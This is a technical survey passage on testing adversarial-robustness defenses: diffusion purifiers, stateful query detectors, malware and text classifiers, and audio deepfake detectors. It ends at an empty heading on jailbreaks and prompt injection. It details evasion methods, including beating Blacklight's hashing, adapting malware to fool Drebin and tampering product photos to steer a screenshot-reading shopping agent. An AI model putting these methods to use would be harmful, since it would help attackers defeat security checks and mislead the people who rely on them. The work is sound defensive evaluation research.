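Structural similarity is the worst option under the stronger attack, even though it looks like the best one in the first two columns of results. Keeping the output close to the input presumably preserves the attacker's changes along with the picture.

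Exact gradients lowered accuracy much more for the energy-based defense from *Stochastic Security*, which cleans a picture in 1,500 small steps. Its original evaluation reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA. Du and colleagues replaced its activation functions with smooth ones to compute good gradients, and an attack using those gradients cut accuracy to 6.08%. The smooth version still had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA, so the replacement alone doesn't explain the fall.

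### Repeated submissions and smoother changes

A deployed purifier usually cleans each input once, so an attacker can submit the same picture again and hope that different noise will make the attack succeed. DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, is counted as successful if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label. The limit of ten is meant to represent a login system that blocks the user after ten attempts. The attack is based on the assumption that only some random paths through the purifier are vulnerable, and that gradients from the other paths are misleading.

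Kassis and colleagues repeated this test with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 pictures, using a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16.

| Attack | Any of ten, published | Any of ten, corrected gradients | Majority of ten, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

The published standard attack was PGD and the corrected one was AutoAttack, so that row overstates the effect of the correction. Kassis and colleagues conclude that special attacks on diffusion purifiers are unnecessary once the gradients are computed correctly. The majority-vote results support this conclusion. But in the any-of-ten test, DiffHammer succeeded on 18 more of the 256 pictures than the standard attack did, a difference that is probably not due to chance.

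With the smaller classifier from the earlier comparison, DiffPure kept 30.86% accuracy when the attacker needed to succeed on only one of 20 purifications of the final image.

Their last attack changes the kind of perturbation. PGD often moves neighboring pixels in opposite directions, producing a fine grain that noise easily hides. The new attack passes its changes through learned filters that spread them over neighboring pixels. It limits LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal features that is meant to match human perception, rather than the change to each pixel. Against a majority vote over 128 purifications, it left 2.73% accuracy with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one. On ImageNet, it left 0% with each of three classifiers.

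These results undermine a common argument for purification, that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training while a purifier should also handle other kinds. They don't refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255, because the pictures may exceed that limit.

### Realistic compression and TARO

Some newer purifiers have held up better. Räber and colleagues studied learned compression models, some of which invent plausible detail to replace what they discard. If compression removes the texture of leaves, a realistic model fills in new leaves. The group attacked these models directly with PGD and also used BPDA, substituting the identity function or a trained imitation of the model when computing gradients. They also tried to distort the compressed picture as much as possible, and used gradients from less realistic versions of the same model.

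Two of the models, MRIC and CRDR, have a setting for realism. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the results were:

| Model and setting | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC, low realism | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes the defense robust and that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. The comparison does show that realistic models are harder to attack, but how much harder is less certain, because the attacks normally ran for only ten steps and MRIC was attacked only with PGD. Even if the figures are right, the defense fails on 79% of pictures at 8/255, so it is far from secure.

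*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) makes a much bolder claim, reporting 88.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well above adversarial training. The method cleans a picture by repeatedly moving it towards a target built from two denoised versions. The version denoised from heavy noise supplies the overall structure, and the one denoised from light noise supplies detail.

Their paper also warns that attacks on this kind of defense can compute the wrong gradient. Each cleaning step uses a gradient, and the attacker has to differentiate through it. PyTorch, the software most researchers use, treats this inner gradient as a constant unless the programmer sets an option called create_graph. Suppose a step subtracts a gradient term of 1.5z from a pixel value z, leaving −0.5z. The true slope is −0.5, so raising the input lowers the output. If PyTorch treats 1.5z as a constant, it computes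 a slope of 1, and the attack pushes the pixel the wrong way.

Wesego and Rooshenas found this mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, which cleans pictures using the image-and-text model CLIP. The reported accuracies of its two versions under AutoAttack were 91.1% and 88.0%. Both fell to 0.0% when the missing part of the gradient was restored.

TARO's headline figure comes from 20 attack steps with a one-step approximation of the gradient. When its designers attacked the whole cleaning process using AutoAttack with EOT, accuracy fell to 71.09%. That test covered 128 pictures, so the margin of error is about eight points either way. Against DiffPure, the same attack had been 17 points weaker than PGD with EOT. A variant of TARO that adds a learned model of typical attacks kept 87.50% accuracy in the same test.

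Under PGD, TARO's basic version kept 69% accuracy for l2 changes up to 0.5, compared with 88% for l-infinity changes up to 8/255. Every other purifier in the comparison did better on the l2 test. An l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture moves each value by 2.3/255, so many successful l2 examples may also satisfy the l-infinity limit. Counting the ones that do would be a quick check on the 88%. TARO is unbroken so far, but it shouldn't be called robust until someone attacks the full process with PGD and many random draws.

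### What purification still offers

DiffPure provides some robustness, but less than adversarial training. At 8/255, the undefended classifier gets every picture wrong, while DiffPure still gets over 40% right when the attacker has exact gradients and no retries. In Lee and Kim's comparison, an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 got 66% right under PGD, and its accuracy on unperturbed pictures was only about three points below DiffPure's. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, while Lee and Kim report 39% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

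Combining diffusion purification with adversarial training doesn't help either. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy under attack fell from 69% to 58%.

Purification is more useful against attackers who don't know about it. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 4/255, ordinary PGD on the classifier alone succeeded against DiffPure on 6.0% of images, barely more than the 4.8% misclassified without an attack. But if attackers know that some purifier is in use, keeping the choice of purifier secret gives little protection. Adversarial examples that the group computed through a simple three-step diffusion purifier, with the same classifier behind it, succeeded 63.6% of the time against DiffPure and 82.2% against JPEG, even though the attack had no access to either.

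Developers now consider purifiers for AI agents that read screenshots, where a seller could tamper with a product photo to make the agent choose that product. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, attacked such an agent on simulated shopping pages, allowing visible changes of up to 64/255. The agent kept 85.0% accuracy under attack with a diffusion purifier, compared with at most 40.0% with JPEG and other simple transformations that reduced its accuracy without an attack no more than the purifier did. The attackers knew the agent's model but not the purifier, and accounting for the defense can make an attack much more effective. In an earlier study that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG cut the success rate of attacks on a similar agent from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimizing the attack through JPEG raised it back to 53.3%.

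## Testing defenses against attackers who can only send queries

Most of the attacks discussed so far need the model's weights to compute gradients. Many companies keep their weights private and let customers send inputs through a website or an API, and some defenses are designed only for this setting. These defenses are meant to detect an attack in progress, or to make it require more queries than anyone would pay for. Before testing one, an evaluator has to know whether the system returns scores or only a label, how many queries and accounts the attacker may use, and what happens after the system flags a query.

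### Attacking without gradients

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient. Let f be the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so that the attack succeeds when f falls below zero. The attacker tries m random directions u₁ to u_m, moves a small distance μ along each, and computes

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

If μ is 0.01 and f falls from 0.500 to 0.498 along one direction, the slope in that direction is −0.2. The attacker averages over many directions to get a rough gradient, then uses it to take a PGD step. NES, a common attack of this kind, typically uses 30 directions per step on CIFAR-10.

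Random search doesn't estimate the gradient. The attacker makes a random change to the input, keeps it if f falls, and tries another if it doesn't. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, works this way.

If the system returns only labels, small changes to a correctly classified picture usually produce no visible effect. Attacks such as HopSkipJump therefore start from a picture that the model already gets wrong:

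1. Search along the line between this picture and the original for the point where the label changes.
2. Send noisy copies of that point and note which ones the model gets wrong. The average of their directions shows roughly which way the boundary faces.
3. Step away from the boundary in that direction, then return to step 1 from the new point, which is usually closer to the original.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tests several score-based attacks on undefended models, allowing changes of up to 0.05 (12.75/255). Square Attack needed an average of 115 queries on CIFAR-10 and 74 on ImageNet, and NES needed 347 and 1,406. Attacks that see only labels usually need far more queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports 20,000 to 24,000 for HopSkipJump and 30,000 to 35,000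 for the older Boundary Attack.

### Looking for near-duplicate queries

All these attacks send many nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do. A stateful defense stores past queries and looks for this pattern. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first one in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A neural network turns each picture into a short list of numbers that barely changes if someone shifts or rotates the picture. The detector compares each new query with the 50 most similar ones from the same account and bans the account if their average distance from the new query is too small. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if they arrived in random order.

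Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers can open as many accounts as they like, so their system keeps one store for all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. For CIFAR-10, Blacklight rounds pixel values to steps of 50, cuts the picture into overlapping runs of 20 values and hashes each run into a code that changes completely if any rounded value in the run changes. Fifty of these codes form the picture's fingerprint. Rounding removes most small changes, so two queries from the same attack share most of their codes. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and none succeeded.

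### OARS and the 2026 reply

The attacker also learns from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) uses this in an attack strategy called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The attacker first looks for the smallest noise that gets past the similarity check. For NES on CIFAR-10, the search covers noise levels from 0.05 to 0.5. The attacker sends 20 noisy copies at the midpoint, 0.275, then tries 0.1625 if the system accepts them all or a higher level if it rejects any. Ten rounds take 200 queries.

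The attack then runs with noise of that size and replaces any rejected query with a fresh draw. OARS adjusts step sizes in the same way, and it stops each search for the boundary before two queries get too close together. The noisy queries can change the picture by more than the limit allows, because only the final picture has to respect it.

Feng and colleagues tested six attacks on Blacklight, using 100 pictures per dataset and a limit of 0.05. The standard versions, which stopped at the first rejection, never succeeded. Chen and colleagues had proposed evading detection by randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each query. This didn't help any attack much except Square Attack, whose success rate rose to 33% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet. The table shows the results with OARS and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

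| Attack | Model output used | CIFAR-10 | Queries | ImageNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | scores | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | label | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | label | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | label | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | label | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

Even without the search for a noise level, SurFree reached 79% success on CIFAR-10 by replacing rejected queries and continuing. Much of Blacklight's apparent strength against this attack therefore came from testing it with an attacker who gave up as soon as a query was rejected.

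Commercial services charge about $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so Feng and colleagues estimated that getting past the defense adds at most $18 to the cost of attacking each picture. A stricter similarity threshold raised Blacklight's false positives from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The researchers also considered having the defense return random labels instead of rejecting queries. This would hide the check from the attacker, but anyone who sent the same unaltered picture twice might get a wrong label.

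Lee and colleagues found an even simpler way around Blacklight. They shifted one value in every run of 20 up or down by 50, which moves it to a different rounding step. This changes nearly all the codes but leaves 95% of the picture unchanged. Boundary Attack evaded Blacklight with this trick, which took few test queries to set up.

Their own detector has two stages. The first, a similarity check, rounds more coarsely, in steps of 80, and adds secret randomness to the rounding. This flags more innocent queries, so the second stage uses a statistical test to check whether the scores in a group of similar queries depend on the scores before them. In an attack they do, because the attacker chooses each query using earlier answers. The second stage helps with sequences of stills from fixed cameras, where Blacklight wrongly flagged at least 96 of 100 and the new detector flagged none.

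OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack never succeeded against the new similarity check within 50,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack's noise had a standard deviation of 8.1 against this check and 4.0 against Blacklight. Lee and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade the check only with changes so large that they defeat the purpose of the attack.

The evidence for this is thin. The noise figures describe the attacker's trial queries, which don't need to pass for the original, and 8.1 is only a faint grain if the scale is the usual 0 to 255. Lee and colleagues used 20 pictures per dataset, and 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. They also left out four of the six OARS attacks, including the two that use scores. Most worrying, their OARS attacks also failed on every CIFAR-10 picture against Blacklight, where Feng and colleagues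 had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. That difference is unexplained, so the zeros may reflect a weak attack.

### The cost of averaging out noise

Other defenses answer every query but make the scores less informative, for instance by adding random noise to the input, to the network's inner values or to the output. Suppose the noise on f has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the attacker wants to detect the drop of 0.002 from the earlier example. With one query at each of the two points, the noise on the difference is 0.02√2, or about 0.028. That is 14 times the drop, so the attacker gets the direction right only about 53% of the time. Averaging n queries at each point divides the noise by √n:

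$$\frac{0.02\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 800$$

With 800 queries at each point, 1,600 in total, the attacker gets the direction right about 98% of the time. A hundred such comparisons take 160,000 queries and cost $160 to $240 at the prices above.

An attacker can usually avoid most of these queries. A larger trial change that moves f by 0.02 needs only eight queries at each point for the same reliability, because the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change in score. The attacker also doesn't have to get every comparison right, since many steps that are slightly better than chance add up, as they did in Gao and colleagues' attacks on random preprocessing.

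Dashtbani and colleagues measured the effect of averaging on CIFAR-10. They ran Square Attack for up to 1,000 steps, with one, five or ten queries per step. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Defense | One query | Five queries | Ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Noise on the logits | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Noise on inner values | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
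| Logits times a random factor, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Logits times a random factor, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Random Logit Scaling, the paper's own defense, multiplies all the logits by one random factor. This never changes the label, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. The defense has the best results in the table, but averaging over repeated queries is the wrong attack to test it with. The factor cancels in a ratio of logit gaps such as the DLR loss, so an attacker can optimize that loss using one query per point.

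If the system returns probabilities, differences between their logarithms give the same ratio, unless a large factor makes the small probabilities round to zero. The last two rows of the table therefore probably overstate how well the defense protects against an attacker who knows how it works.

### The Pendulum attack and gradient confusion

A defense can also change the scores it returns without using randomness. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, adjusts the logits so that as the true margin shrinks steadily, the reported margin, which the attacker uses as its loss, falls, rises and falls again. An attacker who accepts only changes that lower the reported margin gets stuck in the first trough.

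Dashtbani and colleagues designed the Pendulum attack to escape troughs in the reported margin. After k failed attempts in a row, it starts accepting changes that raise the margin, and after another k failures it switches back. On CIFAR-10, with k = 10 and up to 10,000 queries, this raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 46% to 81%. The average number of queries in successful attacks rose from 115 to 2,946, probably in part because an attack that climbs out of a trough can go back the way it came.

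Later in 2026, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues proposed a defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* and tested it against attacks including Pendulum. The two papers share an author. For each query, the defense searches for output probabilities whose gradient points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change in the probabilities to 0.5. It reduced Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 31%, compared with 43% for AAA. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, Pendulum succeeded 30% of the time against gradient confusion and 41% against AAA.

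That comparison is weak evidence of how well a defense resists a determined attacker. Javeri and colleagues stopped every attack at 1,000 queries, about a third of the average number Pendulum had needed against AAA. Neither of their two adaptive attacks was designed for gradient confusion. One was Pendulum, which exploits AAA's waves, and the other averaged ten answers per query, which gains nothing against a defense without randomness. On the same transformer, plain Square Attack succeeded 34% of the time, more than either adaptive attack.

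The proposed explanation also looks incomplete. Over 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by the defended scores differed from the true direction by 25 to 28 degrees on average. A step that is 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of a perfect step, so the wrong direction alone can hardly explain such a large drop in success. A tester should find out what else is stopping the attack before concluding that the defense is robust.

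### Labels, extra accounts and transferred examples

Random Logit Scaling and gradient confusion leave the label unchanged, so they do nothing against an attack that uses only labels. At best, they force the attacker to make as many queries as a label-only attack needs. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that label-only attacks need many more queries. The limit still matters in practice, because even 24,000 queries, the high end of Lee and colleagues' range for HopSkipJump, would cost only $24 to $36.

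Attackers can get around per-account detectors by opening new accounts. Chen and colleagues measured their defense by the number of accounts an attacker would have to open, on the assumption that each one requires something such as a valid phone number. Feng and colleagues ran ordinary attacks against Chen's detector on CIFAR-10 and moved to a new account after each ban. Square Attack needed two accounts on average, SurFree three and HopSkipJump 21, and at least 98% of the attacks succeeded. Switching accounts doesn't help against Blacklight, because its store is shared across accounts, but OARS works against Blacklight from a single account.

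None of these defenses can detect an adversarial example that the attacker computed on another model and submitted once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding ensemble adversarial training, which lowers the error rate on transferred examples but leaves it high.

An attacker can improve the transfer by training a substitute on the defended system's own labels, as Papernot and colleagues did. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues tried this on nine defenses, including BaRT and k-Winners-Take-All, in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. None of the nine was a stateful or score-bending defense, but the attack should work against those too. The attacker sends ordinary pictures that are all different, so a duplicate detector has nothing to flag, and score-bending defenses don't change the labels the substitute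 learns from.

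## Testing malware, text and other non-image classifiers

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by up to 8/255 without changing what it shows. For most other inputs, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the changed input still does what the attacker wants. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, while adding a megabyte of data that the program never reads may have no effect on it. One new word can turn a friendly review into a hostile one. Testers therefore need other rules for deciding which inputs count as valid attacks.

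### From a list of features to a working file

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues distinguish attacks in the problem space from attacks in the feature space. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs and sentences, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that a classifier computes from them. For example, Drebin, an Android malware detector, turns each app into a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Each feature has a weight, and Drebin flags the app if the weights of the features present add up to more than zero.

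Attacking the list of features is easy because the weights show which ones to change. But the attacker also has to build an app with the new features, and that may be impossible. In network traffic, for example, ten packets with an average size of 100 bytes add up to 1,000 bytes. An attack on the features might lower the total to 900 without changing the packet count or the average, which cannot happen in real traffic.

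Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a realistic attack:

| Constraint | Malicious app | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | the attacker can add code but perhaps not remove any | the attacker can swap words for synonyms |
| Preserved semantics | the app still does its harm | the meaning stays the same |
| Plausibility | an analyst would take it for a normal app | it reads as if a person wrote it |
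| Robustness to preprocessing | the change survives the removal of unused code | the change survives a spelling checker |

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics by a set of tests that both the original and the modified program must pass. The result is only as reliable as those tests. The fourth constraint, robustness to preprocessing, also matters outside software. One audio attack they review still worked after MP3 compression but failed when played through the air.

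Meeting these constraints usually changes more features than the attacker intended:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Here z is the original app, T is the change to it and φ computes the features. The original features are x, the intended change is δ, and η contains the side effects. Suppose an app has a total of 0.6. In feature space, adding one feature with a weight of −0.8 lowers the total to −0.2, and the app passes. But the code that produces this feature also needs a permission with a weight of 0.5, so the real app has a total of 0.3 and the detector flags it. The attacker has to add more harmless-looking code, whose features contribute another −0.5, to get back to −0.2.

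Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working attack on a real file requires a successful attack in feature space, provided that the feature-space limits allow every feature change that modifying a real file can produce. A successful feature-space attack guarantees a working attack on a real file if the attacker can set every feature independently, as with pixels, but not in general.

### A hardened Android detector

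Sec-SVM is a version of Drebin that caps the weight of each feature, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. This makes the detector more robust against attackers who can change only a limited number of features. Pierazzi and colleagues instead copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones, in places where it would never run. A single piece of copied code can add many features at once. Every app they managed to build evaded the detector it was built to fool, whether Drebin or Sec-SVM. Before any attack, Sec-SVM also caught only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, while Drebin caught 5,330.

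The 100% success rate excluded apps that crashed the code-copying software. For the rest, the group checked only that the apps installed and started in an emulator, and relied on the attack's design to preserve their behavior.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the attack with the released code. The code built only four of 100 apps against Drebin, none of which ran, and it built none against Sec-SVM. They repaired the code twice and wrote their own attack, DroidBreaker, which makes smaller changes. They ran the original and modified versions of each app on a real phone for four minutes each and compared which system functions they called. The table includes two other published attacks, ADE and AdvDroidZero. For ADE, they used apps that its designers had released.

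| Attack | Passed basic checks | Ran without errors | Behaved as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The text of *DroidBreaker* gives 38 instead of 32 for the attack with two repairs. With either figure, a tester who checked only installation would have greatly overstated the success of most of these attacks. AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin with 84% of apps on the older of two datasets, and Scano and colleagues estimate that 48% both evaded it and still worked. They got the 48% by multiplying the evasion rate by the share of working apps, which assumes that broken apps evade detection as often as working ones.

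A strict test can also reject apps that work. In two of DroidBreaker's four failures, the recording software could not follow all the function calls, so those apps may still have worked. The other two apps broke even when the researchers unpacked and repacked them without changes. Running each original app twice and comparing the recordings would show how often the test fails an unaltered app.

The conclusion about Sec-SVM was correct, although the code used to reach it needed repair. DroidBreaker evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM, the hardened version, with all 100 apps. It changed an average of 1.0 features per app to evade Drebin and 6.2 to evade Sec-SVM, so hardening made the attacker change about six times as many features.

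Scano and colleagues also tried their apps on about 70 commercial scanners. The average share of scanners that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. But signing the original app with a new certificate, which leaves its code unchanged, alone lowered the share to 22%. Without that control, the researchers would have credited the attack with the whole drop.

### Thirty Windows detectors

The Windows program format has redundant parts that an attacker can fill or extend without breaking the program, as *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) explains. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors against attacks that overwrite such parts, insert new content or add material copied from harmless programs. Each attack could query the detector up to 500 times. The attack budget was the number of bytes inserted or replaced, and it ranged from a small part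 of the header to several megabytes. The robustness score was the area under the curve of detection rate against budget, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1.

Some of the detectors were smoothed versions of others. These versions adapted randomized smoothing and its robustness certificates to files by taking a vote over altered copies or separate pieces of each file.

| Detector | What it reads | Plain version | Smoothed versions |
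|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | features chosen by experts | 0.80 | none |
| BBDnn | first 100 kilobytes | 0.79 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| MalConv | first 2 megabytes | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| NGramConv | first 500 kilobytes | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| AvastConv | first 500 kilobytes | 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| ResNet18 | the file drawn as a picture | 0.01 | none |

Smoothing lowered the scores of BBDnn and MalConv in every version tested, even though the smoothed detectors faced only attacks computed on other models. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computation and would probably have lowered their scores further. Ponte and colleagues suggest that pieces copied from harmless programs produce a majority of harmless votes. The certificates may still be correct, since they cover only a limited number of changed bytes and some of these attacks added megabytes.

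BBDnn's score of 0.79 may also be too high, because the detector ignores everything after the first 100 kilobytes and much of the injected material probably never reached it. An adaptive attack would keep its changes within the part of the file that the detector reads. The score also barely drops when the detector fails at a few hundred bytes, because it is an area measured on a scale that runs to megabytes. A buyer who worries about small changes should therefore look at the curve.

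### Synonyms that change the meaning

Text attacks have the same problem of validity, but deciding whether an altered sentence is still valid takes human judgment. TextFooler and GeneticAttack replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier gives a different answer. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked the output of both attacks against three requirements: the text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical and not look altered. A computer can easily check a fourth possible requirement, that the text should keep most of its characters.

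One of TextFooler's successful attacks replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike" in a positive film review, changing the classifier's answer to negative. Most people would probably also read the altered review as negative, so it is hard to call the classifier's answer a mistake.

Such cases were common. Human judges used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate whether the altered text kept its meaning, where 4 meant they agreed that it did. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered film reviews classified them correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

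Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but added the grammar checker and stricter limits on how much the meaning of a word or sentence could change. They used human ratings to set those limits. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT, a widely used language model, after training on five tasks.

| Task | TextFooler | With stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
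| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| The same, with more varied texts (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three review tasks, the average rating for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Nearly all of the drop in the attack's success rate came from the limits on meaning. Removing the limit on individual words brought the success rate back up to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points.

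The new figures of 5% to 15% may understate how often valid attacks can fool BERT. The attack could only swap single words, so it never tried a full paraphrase, and the strict similarity limit also rejected some sentences that a person would accept. A better search can also find more successful attacks. On the single sentences, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded 12.0% of the time under the same constraints, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, though it needed far more queries.

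That comparison reversed an earlier ranking. TextFooler's designers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but they had also allowed looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues ran both methods under TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack had the higher success rate, 95.0% to 91.1%. Success rates for two attacks are comparable only if both follow the same constraints.

### Too many inputs or too few

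Excluding possible inputs from an evaluation makes a defense look better than it is. For anyone who relies on the result, this mistake is more dangerous than allowing impossible inputs, which makes the defense look worse than it is.

Requiring attack text to be grammatical can be right for testing one system and wrong for another. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) supports the requirement because a grammar checker could easily detect the errors. But spammers misspell words on purpose, and Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work on spam filters for starting from this habit. A spam filter test that required correct spelling would leave out the real attack. If the deployed system has a grammar checker, the tester should include it in the system under attack instead of assuming that it works.

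Limits on the number of features an attacker may change can be too strict in the same way. A contest described in *DeepTrust* (2025) tests Android detectors in both feature space and problem space, and allows at most 100 features to be changed. An attacker has little reason to stop there. Without access to the detector's weights, the DroidBreaker attack changed an average of more than 300 parts of each app, such as permissions and web addresses, yet the app grew by only 0.65%.

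A tester who is unsure about a constraint can report two success rates, one with the constraint and one without. If the rates differ widely, as they did for TextFooler, readers know the result depends mainly on which inputs the tester accepted.

### Fake speech

Audio is more like images than like programs, because an attacker can change each number in a recording slightly and it will still play. Limiting the norm of the change therefore makes sense, at least when the attacker submits a file directly. As with images, testing with weak attacks can make a defense look more robust than it is.

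*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) presents a defense for detectors of computer-generated speech. The defense cleans a recording lightly with a diffusion model. If the detector's score shifts a lot, it cleans the recording more heavily, and otherwise it passes the original on unchanged. Kayhan and Yan measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, and added the rates for clean and attacked recordings. For two detectors, the sum was 5.61% and 5.18% when the attacks weren't designed around the defense, but rose to 25.00% and 14.17% when an attack was. On the first detector, the simpler defense of rounding the sound values did better, at 20.00%.

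The second test used 120 fake recordings instead of 600 and only one kind of attack, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. The attack used BPDA with the identity function in place of the cleaning step. This shortcut works poorly against diffusion models that clean pictures, so the defense may be weaker than even the higher figures suggest.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

People who sell malware or run phishing sites may never use any of these methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that such attackers do. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that they could trace to adversarial examples. A security company also gave them data on about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector could not classify confidently. Most of the pages were unlike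 anything in the training data. The pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. A spammer has to get past all of them, and the first ones block bulk activity, including attacks that rely on many queries. Researchers rarely test systems like this. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

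*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers can't get gradients from a deployed network monitor and that simple changes made blindly are the practical threat.

This is good evidence about common attacks, but it can't rule out skilled ones. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. A strong attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been in the sample. People also can't report evasions they never noticed. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

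Attackers can evade a detector without access to its gradients. Gradients help a tester find weaknesses quickly, but others can find the same weaknesses by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who runs the same kind of search with random guesses instead of gradients. The gradient-free version of DroidBreaker evaded four Android detectors with 94% to 100% of apps from the older dataset, using at most 40 queries per app. This is a strong reason to keep worst-case tests, particularly for malware, where the attacker can keep trying and gains a lot from one success.

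Apruzzese and colleagues are right that the threat model should cover the whole system and the attacker's costs. They also see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Such a defense can be worth deploying if its designers claim no more than that and test it against the tricks criminals already use. Gradient attacks don't replace those tests, because a phishing detector could resist every small change to a known page and still miss a new page unlike anything in its training data.

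## Testing defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection

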